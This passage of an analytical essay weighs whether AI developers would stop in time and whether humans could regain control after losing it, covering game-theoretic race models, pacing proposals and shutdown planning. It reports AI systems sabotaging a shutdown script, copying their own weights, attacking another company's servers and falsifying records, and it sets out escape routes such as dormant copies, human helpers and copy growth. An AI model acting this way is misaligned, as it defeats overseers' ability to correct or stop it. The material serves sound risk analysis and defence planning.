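The best reason to prefer a slow rise is that developers have often made AI more capable and easier to control at the same time. Arifette and Dabert, two master's students, compare ChatGPT with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist messages within hours of its release in 2016. ChatGPT is far more capable and far more reliable. More time between generations would let developers make more repairs of this kind. In the handover calculation, a better chance of repair in each generation makes it more likely that later systems have the intended goals.

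But Tay's faults were obvious. Extra time helps less when a fault stays hidden until a system is powerful, and recent systems have become harder to oversee.

People may also resist a slow loss of control. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual disempowerment scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out conflict and collective action, which could slow the process or change its direction. Jedlička borrows from the history of warfare the idea that technology creates options but people decide whether to take them.

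This is a good objection to treating the outcome as inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but argue that competitors will displace those who resist. They describe strong pressures without measuring them against opposing forces, so their argument establishes a danger but doesn't support a forecast. In Jedlička's account, the mere expectation of superintelligence could cause sudden upheaval, much as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, so there may be no calm period in which to fix things.

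A fast rise could be safe if the first systems reliably had the right goals. It would then leave less time for rivals to build dangerous systems and for institutions to drift away from human interests. But nearly everything would depend on alignment work done before the rise, with little chance to correct it. Experiments so far show progress on flaws that researchers already know how to measure, which is not enough to justify taking that risk. Whoever controlled the leading project could also gain enormous power over everyone else.

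### Which premises depend on speed

A slow rise counts most directly against premise 2, because it could mean that progress isn't accelerating much. But Hanson and Christiano both expect growth to speed up, so their arguments mainly challenge the idea of a sudden, concentrated explosion. Premise 1 could be true at any speed, and so could premise 3, since AI might take decades to pass the human level and still end up far above it.

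A slower rise makes premise 4 less likely if people use the extra time to find faults and stop dangerous projects. That mostly reduces the risk of active loss. For passive loss, a slower rise gives people more time to resist but also more time to become dependent on AI. Premise 5 depends more on how powerful AI is when people try to regain control, and on how much they can still do without it, than on how quickly it became powerful.

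## Why might developers not stop in time?

A slower rise in capability helps only if the people who could stop a dangerous project do so. The second half of premise 4 is that they won't, although many of them publicly acknowledge the danger. Even careful people can fail to stop if each expects the others to carry on.

### Conitzer's game

Conitzer treats the decision whether to start recursive self-improvement as a game between two players, which could be companies or countries. Both decide at the same time. A player that starts gains a benefit of 1, but each process started causes expected damage d to both players. If neither starts, both get zero.

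Suppose d is 3/4 and the damage from two processes adds up. If both companies start, each gets 1 − 3/4 − 3/4, or −0.5. The table gives company A's payoff first and company B's second.

| | B starts | B doesn't start |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | −0.5, −0.5 | 0.25, −0.75 |
| A doesn't start | −0.75, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

A does better by starting, whatever B does. It gets −0.5 instead of −0.75 if B starts, and 0.25 instead of zero if B doesn't. B faces the same choice, so both start and each gets −0.5, although each would have gotten zero if neither had started. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

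In this version, starting changes a player's own payoff by 1 − d and lowers the other player's by d. If d is below 1/2, both players start and both gain. If d is between 1/2 and 1, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and an agreement to stop will not hold unless something punishes a player for breaking it. If d is above 1, a player that starts loses more than it gains, so each should stop even without an agreement. Conitzer thinks most people at the workshop he attended in October would put d far above 1.

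Even if they are right, a player might still start, because the damage from two processes may not add up. If either every such process ends in catastrophe or none does, and nobody knows which, a second process adds no danger. With d at 3/2, a player that starts gets −0.5 whatever the other does. A player that stays out gets zero if the other stays out, and −1.5 if the other starts. Staying out is now stable if both expect it, but so is starting.

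Conitzer compares this to two people who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone. But if one is lighting candles anyway, the other may reason that their own candles won't change whether the house burns down, so they might as well enjoy them. He suspects that people could only get into this situation gradually, by forming the habit when the candles were small. AI companies have a similar habit of pushing ahead with each new method.

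He expects the truth to lie between the two extremes. The next table adds a middle case, in which the second process does half as much extra damage as the first.

| d | Damage adds up | Second process adds half | Second process adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | both start and gain | both start and gain | both start and gain |
| 0.75 | Prisoner's Dilemma | Prisoner's Dilemma | both start and gain |
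| 1.5 | each stops alone | starting and stopping both stable | starting and stopping both stable |
| 3 | each stops alone | each stops alone | starting and stopping both stable |

The right-hand column seems closest to a permanent loss of control. The companies use similar methods, so a flaw in one system is likely to be in the others too, and humanity can lose control for good only once. In this case, a player's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If d is 1.5, a player should start if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to start. If d is 10, the threshold is 90%. "They will do it anyway" can therefore be a sound reason to start, but only for a player who is confident that it is true.

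A valuable lead makes stopping harder. Suppose the only player to start gains an extra 1 and the player left behind loses an extra 1. In the version where damage adds up, d = 1.5 was high enough for each player to stop on its own before the lead was included. Now the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma again, in which a player that starts alone gets 0.5, the one left behind gets −2.5, and each gets −2 if both start.

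Nobody has measured these payoffs, and real players disagree about them. If one company believes that d is 0.25, it will start whatever the others think. A rival that believes d is 1.5, and that the damage doesn't grow when more companies start, should then start as well, so one optimistic company can be enough to set off others. But the game has only one round, while real companies can watch each other and slow down in steps. They also don't face a single moment of decision, though Conitzer points out that people could create one by defining a clear red line.

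### What developers have said and done

The argument assumes that people who see the danger will keep developing AI anyway. The leading companies' behavior since the summer of 2026 has been more mixed. In June, Anthropic asked AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*.

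On 28 July, 1,134 employees of the leading companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. They warned that AI capability could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. The number of signatories soon rose to 1,224, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, supports the request and notes that the signatories want the means to slow down later, not a slowdown now. The Decoder adds that the signatories disagree with one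 another. The letter is good evidence that people inside the companies believe they can't stop alone, but it doesn't show that they agree on when to stop.

Some companies did slow down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its work on its most advanced models after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. In November, Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It says no incident prompted the delay, which freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

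These steps are evidence against the crudest form of the assumption, since companies accepted some delay without any law requiring it. But the pauses were partial or lasted only weeks, and each company decided for itself when to resume. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their strongest internal models are no longer safe to release. Some want to stop training new ones, but so far the companies have not done so.

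### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the most detailed proposal for slowing down to come from inside a leading company. His reasons were that AI was advancing drastically faster because it increasingly helped to build its next generation, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of badly aligned agents would do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

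Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time. Today's models can cheat, deceive and attack computers, so researchers have something to study. He argues that researchers could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two to work on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability.

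On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Parekh (2026) summarizes most of them in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*.

1. Companies would assess the risks of every frontier model from the start of its training or internal use, including models they never release.
2. Government agencies, or outside firms they license, would test the models, and the government could block a release or a training run.
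3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the access of an employee, as bank supervisors do.
4. After training a new frontier model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones.
5. A qualified agency would hold back models that reached a given level of capability without safeguards to match.

Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build the technology first, values its benefits, and believes that developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

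Anthropic recommends a 60-day waiting period for everyone but has adopted one of only 14 days for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the pressure on companies to satisfy investors and keep up in the race. Amodei calls the 14-day period an experiment and a first step that Anthropic may extend. Still, choosing a shorter wait when acting alone is much what a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma would do.

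### How much time would a wait buy?

A waiting-period rule would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by much less than the extra year or two Amodei wants, according to Gould and Bostock (2026) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They tested the rule in a takeoff model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days.

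The 60-day wait has a small effect on research because the company keeps using its best existing model. Suppose the new model would make research 1.3 times as fast as the old one does. In 60 days with the old model, the company does the research it would have done in 46 days with the new one, so it loses only two weeks. If the new model would double the pace of research, the company loses 30 days. The rule therefore delays research most when a new model is much better than the last, which is also when people most need time to examine it. The rule also sets a minimum time between model generations, which would slow an acceleration but not necessarily prevent it.

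The mathematician Olle Häggström wants development to stop completely and finds even this comparison generous. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) pictures a car in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where slowing down is no substitute for stopping. He optimistically assumes that dangerous levels of capability are six generations away. Even if all work stopped during every 14-day wait, the waits would add only 84 days.

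Both criticisms apply only to the wait. The power to block a training run could provide far more time, if an agency were willing to use it. Parekh describes this power as close to a licence to train and calls it the most far-reaching idea in the essay.

### Support and the charge of regulatory capture

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei's September essay within hours of its publication. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported its general direction. Later that month, the companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to regulate themselves.

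On the day the November essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would raise the limits only after proving their safeguards. Parekh notes that OpenAI does not specify a waiting period, any enforcement or a role for government. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. The general aim therefore has wide support, but *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception of Amodei's specific proposals outside Anthropic as chilly.

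David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that big companies use to keep out smaller rivals. Assessments and audits are fixed costs that a large laboratory with one family of models can absorb. Sacks argues they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

A company stuck in a Prisoner's Dilemma would ask for rules that bind its rivals, but so would a company that wanted to shut them out, so you can't tell the motive from the request alone. The details of the rules are more informative. Sacks's objection is strong against rules that cover every model, but weak against rules that apply only to the few companies at the frontier, which can afford to comply. But those rules would leave out smaller models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, which safety advocates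 also worry about.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Sacks had told the companies to slow down on their own if they were worried and to stop asking for anything in return. In Conitzer's game, this is good advice when d is above 1 and damage adds up, since a company that believes both conditions hold has no reason to wait for others to slow down. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a company that followed the advice would give up its own benefit and still suffer the damage its rival caused.

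Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on official approval. Liability can solve a Prisoner's Dilemma in principle. If A had to compensate B for the damage of 0.75 in the first table, starting alone would bring A −0.5 instead of 0.25, so A would not start. This works well if courts still function and companies can still pay after the damage, but it fails for an irreversible loss of control because nobody could collect the compensation. Amodei wants liability to apply alongside regulation. Sacks may think d is small, since he told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that the fears are "becoming a panic".

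### Reporting, limits and targeted pauses

Chan and colleagues set out options for governments without choosing a single plan. The first is to find out how companies are using AI internally. Companies use their best systems internally before they release them, and current reporting laws either don't properly cover that use or don't specify what to report. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report figures on automation and the pace of progress, how they supervise AI systems that do research, how they decide to give those systems more work, and any incidents. Outside auditors could also evaluate a system before its developer uses it internally. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already places resident inspectors in power plants.

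A government could also limit how far capability may rise within a given period. This would prevent a company from weakening the effect of Amodei's waiting period by training fewer models with a larger jump between them. But enforcing a legal limit requires a good measure of progress. Suppose the law allowed progress at up to twice the pace before October 2025. The range of METR's estimate for Anthropic extends well above and below that limit, so a court could not use it to determine whether the company had broken the law.

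The most targeted option is to work with a data centre's operator to prepare ways to pause particular automated research there. Customers could keep using their chatbots while the research agents stopped. OpenAI's staff were slow to stop the tests behind the Hugging Face attack, mainly because they hadn't understood what they were seeing. A ready-made way to pause the work would have made it easier to act on a suspicion, though it would not have helped them understand what was happening. Chan and colleagues also suggest running risky tests on isolated networks.

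They want governments to prepare these options in advance, because an intelligence explosion would outpace normal lawmaking. The options let development continue unless something triggers a restriction, so they work only if somebody notices the trigger and acts on it.

### A long prohibition

A prohibition would reverse that default by putting the burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. The ban would have no fixed end date. The AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatories.

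In Conitzer's game, a lasting ban is the best outcome if d is well above 1 and nobody knows how to lower it, but a temporary stop is better if time can lower d. In the first table's example, suppose that waiting reduces the benefit by a tenth but lowers d from 3/4 to 1/4. If both players wait and then start, each gets 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, compared with −0.5 if both start now and zero if neither ever starts. Much therefore depends on whether alignment research would make enough progress during the stop to lower d.

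A ban also gets harder to enforce the longer it lasts. Governments can count chips more easily than they can judge software, but better software reduces the number of chips a project needs. If software kept becoming three times as efficient every year, a system that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years and two in ten. A ban lasting decades would therefore have to restrict research on algorithms too, which people can do with far less equipment.

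The milder options and a ban both need inspectors, records of large data centres and a way to stop work. Governments could put these in place now without deciding whether they will ever want a ban.

### Verification, abuse and delay

Checking compliance is difficult even within one country. A research agent and a customer's coding agent can run on the same chips and do similar work, so an inspector must know what the work is for. The less likely inspectors are to detect a violation, the larger the penalty must be. In the first table, a player gains 0.25 by breaking an agreement to stop. The penalty must therefore exceed 0.5 if inspectors catch half of all violations, and 2.5 if they catch one in ten, which is two and a half times the whole benefit of self-improvement. Inspectors have an easier job where starting and stopping are both stable, because they mainly have to reassure each side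 that the other has stopped.

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for making any promise to slow down verifiable. They seem a good solution for companies that let them in, but such access would be much harder to obtain between rival countries, and a secret project could bring a decisive military lead. Chan and colleagues warn that this prospect could tempt rivals to strike first, and suggest that countries share information about incidents and early warning signs. The United States and China took a small step of this kind in 2026, when the White House moved to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

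A power to halt research is also open to abuse. Chan and colleagues give the example of a government that slows down every company except a favourite. The US government has already used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks, and it made OpenAI delay the full release of another model (Fortune, 2026). Refusing to write a law therefore doesn't keep the government out of these decisions. Amodei asks for a defined administrative procedure so that officials don't make these decisions arbitrarily and in secret. That safeguard is sensible for any of these plans, but a ban would need it most because officials would hold the power for longer.

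Delay also harms people. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, and Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. This is a serious argument against a ban lasting decades but a weak one against a wait of two or three months, particularly if patients could still benefit from existing models.

As of early December 2026, the United States had no binding rule of this kind in force. VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and are preparing AI legislation. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) points out that any bill must survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation. States can pass stricter laws in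 the meantime. Amodei's 6 to 12 months, counted from September 2026, end between March and September 2027.

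## Could humans regain control after losing it?

People might regain control even if nobody stops a dangerous project in time, but premise 5 is that the loss would be permanent. This premise matters a great deal because a society can recover from a loss of control that lasts a month or even ten years, as countries have recovered from wars and occupations. It is also the hardest premise to test, since a permanent loss has never happened.

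### Degrees of loss

Writers use "loss of control" for very different events. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios, only 12 of them concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. It placed these 12 on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes stopping the AI from doing more. People could regain control of a system quickly and still never repair the damage it had done, which persistence does not measure.

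| Degree | Meaning | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm, easy to contain | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great harm, difficult but possible to contain | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | The greatest possible harm, permanent | 4 |

Stix and colleagues set the upper limit for a deviation at about $1.4 billion in damage, adapting a threshold that US officials use for national emergencies. The eight bounded scenarios include engineered pandemics, a war and failures of critical infrastructure. In one of them, an AI system locks administrators out, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the affected systems offline, although the AI resists removal. All four strict scenarios end in human extinction.

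Two-thirds of the concrete scenarios are therefore not permanent, by definition. That share reflects what writers have imagined and is weak evidence about which outcomes are likely. Stix and colleagues also used the same dollar estimate for both axes, so they never measured persistence separately. A ruinous war that ended after a year would score as more persistent than a quiet takeover that cost little and lasted forever.

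They also left out human disempowerment as too uncertain, though it is one of the main outcomes in premise 5. Sienicki and Sienicki treat it as a catastrophe distinct from extinction and from the collapse of civilization. People might survive and even prosper, but they would have permanently lost their influence over the future and any realistic way to regain it. Handing decisions to AI doesn't count as disempowerment if people can still replace the systems or change the arrangement.

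The most widely used official definition has changed. The first International AI Safety Report, published in 2025, described AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues say that regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". Both versions include losses that people could reverse, because a path may exist without being clear to anyone during a crisis, and the 2026 wording covers recoveries that are "extremely costly" but possible. One can therefore take loss of control, as officially defined, very seriously and still reject premise 5.

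*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its emergency plan on whether recovery would be "extremely costly" or "impossible". Governments need a plan for carrying out an extremely costly recovery. If recovery would be impossible, planning the response is pointless, and the only useful work is to change conditions beforehand so that recovery becomes possible. On this view, whether humans can regain control depends on the AI system's surroundings as well as on the system itself. The same system might be unstoppable in a country whose power stations can be controlled only by software, but stoppable in one where engineers can disconnect them by hand.

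The boundary between the two categories is also unclear. Suppose the only remedy were to cut off electricity to several continents for months. People could physically do this, but if no government ever would, it is hard to call it a realistic way to regain control.

### How a loss could become permanent

To make humans' loss of control permanent, an AI system must do more than escape once. In the usual account, it also prepares for people's attempts to regain control, survives outside its operators' computers, finds people to help it, and becomes too useful to switch off.

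A capable system could expect people to try to shut it down. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour. In 79 of 100 runs, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a script that was due to shut down its computer in the middle of a task. Clearer instructions that shutdown took priority made sabotage rarer but did not eliminate it in every model. The script was easy to disable, and the model was apparently trying to finish its task, so the result is weak evidence about long-term planning. It does show that a system can get around a shutdown mechanism without any special wish to survive.

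The best reply is that foresight does not help an AI get past a barrier that has no way round it. Gruetzemacher draws on researchers at RAND, a US research organization, who want to base defences on physical and mathematical limits that bind even a superintelligence. For example, robots could stop working unless people regularly renewed a cryptographic authorization built into the hardware, and power stations could have manual shutdown controls that no software can override. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that such defences, if they worked, would also protect against a company or state that used a superintelligence to seize power, and that even freely available models would stop being an existential danger. These benefits are a reason to attempt such defences, but they are so large that they also give reason to doubt the defences are achievable.

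The weak point is the people who hold the codes, because an AI that can't break a code may be able to persuade one of them to use it. Gruetzemacher accepts this but still considers it progress if persuasion is an AI's best remaining option, because persuasion can fail and people can report it.

An AI would be much harder to shut down if copies of it were running outside its operator's computers. Leading models already run in several data centres at once, as Vox notes, and stopping one that had copied itself widely might mean shutting down large parts of the internet. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI had shown this kind of persistence only in laboratories. In one experiment, a model copied what it took to be its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers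 online. That evidence is now dated, because OpenAI's agents got into another company's servers in July without having to rent computers.

An AI system's copies still need computers to run on, and a large model spread across ordinary home computers would be extremely slow, if it worked at all. Dormant copies are a harder problem. Gruetzemacher warns that a system could leave behind copies that restart once people restore the networks. He therefore distinguishes containment, which stops a system from acting freely, from neutralization, which removes the threat. If people lift the restrictions after containment alone, they face the same threat again, and the system may have learned from its first attempt.

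Human helpers could give an AI what software lacks, such as hands, legal identities and access to buildings. Some might help out of malice and others because they believe AI should be free of human control. Bengio and colleagues add that people are becoming emotionally attached to AI systems, and that some AI companion apps have tens of millions of users. Helpers would also turn a technical dispute into a political one, because some citizens would oppose shutting the AI down. But any helper might expose the AI's plan, although this is less likely if the helpers think they are working for an ordinary employer.

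Finally, a passive loss of control could leave an AI system too useful to switch off. There are early signs that people lose skills when they rely on AI. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. The decline was small, but it took only months and affected doctors who had learned the job without AI, which the next generation may never do.

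This kind of dependence grows slowly enough for people to respond. Hospitals could have doctors practise without AI, as airlines have pilots practise flying by hand, and power companies could keep manual controls and staff who know how to use them. But these precautions cost money every year and seem unnecessary until they are needed.

### What people would still have on their side

A loss of control is permanent only if every way of regaining it fails. If there were four ways, each with an independent 50% chance of working, all four would fail about 6% of the time. They would not be independent, though, because a system that could disrupt the communications needed for a coordinated shutdown could probably also interfere with the AI systems that people used against it. If the four always succeeded or failed together, the chance that all four fail would be 50%.

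Humans' most solid advantage is that AI depends on physical infrastructure. Gruetzemacher lists data centres, networks, electricity, factories and robots, most of which people run. AI Impacts argues that an AI that suddenly killed everyone would therefore probably doom itself, because nobody would be left to keep the power plants running.

One reply is that this dependence will end once robots can maintain the hardware. Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human had died. It would have to repair power lines, mine quartz, turn it into chips and build the machines that do all this. In January 2026 she thought a self-sufficient AI population was more likely than not within ten years and possible within five.

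The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance that AI will stop needing humans within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a magazine discussion, he and Cotra disagree mainly about why humanoid robots aren't yet very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is their brains, which better AI would fix. Lee thinks their bodies are also far behind. He says robot hands are less sensitive than human hands, and the machines use too much energy and break down too often. He gives the example of a simple delivery robot that worked well six years ago and still isn't everywhere.

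Lee also doubts that AI would know enough. If everyone in the chip industry vanished and left behind only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because much of the knowledge is in the workers' heads. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this knowledge, and that a very intelligent system could work out the rest by trial and error. It might also avoid the need for robots by inventing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

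Lee's examples are good evidence about the next few years but weaker evidence about what would happen after an intelligence explosion, because people designed, financed and sold those robots at a human pace. Even so, mines and factories take time to build whoever designs them, so AI would probably still need people for some time after it became far more capable than they are.

It is less clear how much the period when AI still needs human workers would help, because AI can control people while depending on them. An occupying army, for example, can control the farmers who grow its food. Lee expects that AI could in theory run a whole society by directing workers through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes people would not put up with it. Dependence therefore protects people better against extinction than against disempowerment. It gives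 them power only if enough of the workers AI needs can refuse together.

Failed early escape attempts might alert people to the danger. A misaligned system trying to preserve its goals would have to secretly ensure that its successor shared them. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a system that finds this too risky and flees instead. Its developers notice, and some warn the public. Gruetzemacher similarly suggests that a system that expects to be replaced soon may take big risks. The first serious escape attempts could therefore come from systems too weak to succeed.

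This hope depends heavily on how fast AI improves. If capability rises fast enough, there may be few or no failed attempts between the last harmless system and the first one that people can't stop. People also have to act on what they see, which OpenAI's staff failed to do in June.

People could also use AI to defend themselves. Copies of a rogue AI running on stolen computers would face companies and governments with data centres, legitimate access to the networks, and models that might be as good. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers specialized AI tools as one of three drastic responses. According to Gruetzemacher, the ideas include a program that hunts down a rogue AI and one that spreads through networks to compete with it for computing power. Neither exists, and Vermeer is unsure whether the second could compete effectively.

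Gruetzemacher worries mainly that a defensive AI would probably need as much freedom as the escaped system it was hunting, leaving people with two powerful systems to control. The defensive AI might also have the same flaw as the escaped system, especially if one company had trained both. Defensive AI is therefore more promising when only one system has gone wrong than when the fault lies in training methods that everybody uses.

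### The price of a shutdown

The two other responses Vermeer considers are shutting down the global internet and disabling electronics with an electromagnetic pulse high above the Earth. Gruetzemacher sorts such measures by how much of society they would stop. The mildest measures affect at most one data centre. More severe ones shut down groups of data centres, parts of the internet or fleets of robots. The most severe cut off electricity and industrial production, which would probably harm billions of people by interrupting medical care, food and water.

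The right way to regain control also depends on whether anything is resisting. If AI systems have accidentally provoked one another into escalating reactions, automatic circuit breakers can separate them, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. People can then reset everything fairly quickly. But an adversary would use a quick reset to start again, so people would have to keep each restriction in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

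Officials would have to weigh the harm of a shutdown against the harm of waiting. Let p be the probability that control will be lost for good without a shutdown, L the harm of a permanent loss, C the harm of the shutdown, and s the chance that the shutdown works. Ordering it reduces expected harm if

p > C / (s × L)

Suppose a shutdown would certainly work and would do a tenth as much harm as a permanent loss of control. Officials should then order it if they think p is above 10%. At exactly 10%, nine out of ten shutdowns would be unnecessary, and few governments would stay in power after the first unnecessary shutdown. If the shutdown had only a 50% chance of working, the threshold would rise to 20%. If it were certain to work, and stored food and backup power reduced its harm to a fiftieth of that from a permanent loss, the threshold would fall to 2%.

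Gruetzemacher counts secure food supplies as protection against AI because leaders are more likely to use an off switch if the country can survive it. A credible threat of shutdown might also deter an AI system that weighed its chances, though probably not one that expected its developers to replace it anyway.

The strongest objection is that governments would have to coordinate. An escaped system's copies could be in many countries, and one government that kept its data centres running could preserve them all. Vermeer considers a complete shutdown of the global internet particularly difficult. Gruetzemacher answers that partial disruption can still help, but concedes that the system would probably keep spreading.

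### Response time

Suppose 1,000 copies of an AI system escape and their number doubles every week. If people need 12 weeks to respond effectively, there will be 4,096 (2^12) times as many copies by then. Twelve weeks isn't absurd, since almost ten passed before OpenAI began stopping its agents in 2026.

But each copy needs chips. If a copy needs eight and the system can get access to a million, it can run at most 125,000 copies.

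| Weeks before people respond | Copies with unlimited chips | Copies with a million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 4 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| 7 | 128,000 | 125,000 |
| 12 | 4,096,000 | 125,000 |

With unlimited growth, the copies would need almost 33 million chips by week 12. With a fixed supply of chips, growth stops after about seven weeks. Further delay then adds no copies, but it gives the existing ones time to hide and find helpers. The first weeks matter most for regaining control. Gruetzemacher describes a short period when an escaped system still relies on a few identifiable computers and people have their best chance of stopping it.

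Better software would raise the limit. As Cotra notes, AI systems could make their code more efficient and run more copies on the same hardware, until those improvements ran out and further growth required new chips and power. If efficiency doubled every 4.5 months, the rate at the start of Chan and colleagues' calculation, a million chips could run about 190,000 copies after 12 weeks. If it doubled every two weeks, the rate at the end of that calculation, they could run 8 million, enough for all 4,096,000 copies. So a fixed supply of chips limits the number of copies today but might not at the height of an intelligence explosion. However, the two-week rate assumes the use of all of a leading company's chips, and escaped AIs on stolen machines would presumably improve their software much more slowly.

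If copies double every week and people then remove a share x of them, the number changes by a factor of 2 × (1 − x) each week, so it shrinks only if people remove more than half. Starting from 125,000 copies, removing 60% a week would take about a year to eliminate the last one, and removing 90% would take about eight weeks. A single overlooked copy could fill the million chips again in 17 weeks. The job gets easier if people secure each machine they clear, because that leaves fewer machines for the copies to spread to.

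These numbers show that the outcome depends on how quickly people notice an escaped AI system, how many chips it can reach, and whether the clean-up is complete. People can improve all three in advance. The numbers aren't forecasts, because nobody knows how fast such a system would spread.

### Warning signs and emergency plans

The most detailed public warning system comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. In February 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues adapted a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. They list seven AI behaviours to watch for: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing goals that fitted only the training environment, and gradually drifting from intended behaviour.

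The scale runs from 0 to 5. At level 1, the behaviours appear only in research. At level 2, they occur in isolated cases of ordinary use, and at level 3 they form a consistent pattern. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, concealment and measurable harm, and at level 5 the means of control have failed. The scale also marks a point beyond which people can't return systems to a safe state without destructive measures. Recovery past that point would be very damaging but still possible, unlike recovery from the irreversible loss in premise 5.

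The scale would be hard to use. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, which suggests level 1, but they also took resources without permission, falsified records and harmed a real company, which suggests level 4. A scale based on incident counts may also lead people to act too late, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that dangerous systems may already be in wide use by level 4. They take no position on the current level.

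*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises that tested how officials might respond to a loss of control over AI. Current and former US officials and policy analysts played the president's top security advisers. The scenario began with a cyberattack that killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. A week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible and were spreading through networks worldwide.

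The players disagreed about what to do until they knew who was behind the attack. They wanted to prepare for war if China was responsible, but to work with China immediately to lock down networks if it was a rogue AI. They couldn't do both, so a wrong guess in the first week could have ruined the response. They also thought that the government's ability to shut down infected machines was poor and that the United States had not done the planning it would need. Some measures, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting military communications, made sense whoever was to blame.

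These exercises are useful evidence about gaps in planning, but they don't show that recovery would fail. The scenario assumed that the agents had already spread across the world. The players also made their judgments in a two-hour game, and nobody tried to shut down a real machine.

Some rules now require developers to prepare. Stix and colleagues note that California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers of the most advanced models should identify, respond to and report. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for developers to assess and reduce the risk. Governments' own preparations are harder to establish. Gruetzemacher says that the US Department of Homeland Security is responsible for the country's resilience, but the public can't tell whether its plans would cope with a nationwide loss of infrastructure.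 He also cites a 2026 review of gaps in the UK government's approach. Governments may have secret plans, but these would be difficult to carry out quickly if hospitals, power companies and data centres had never seen them.

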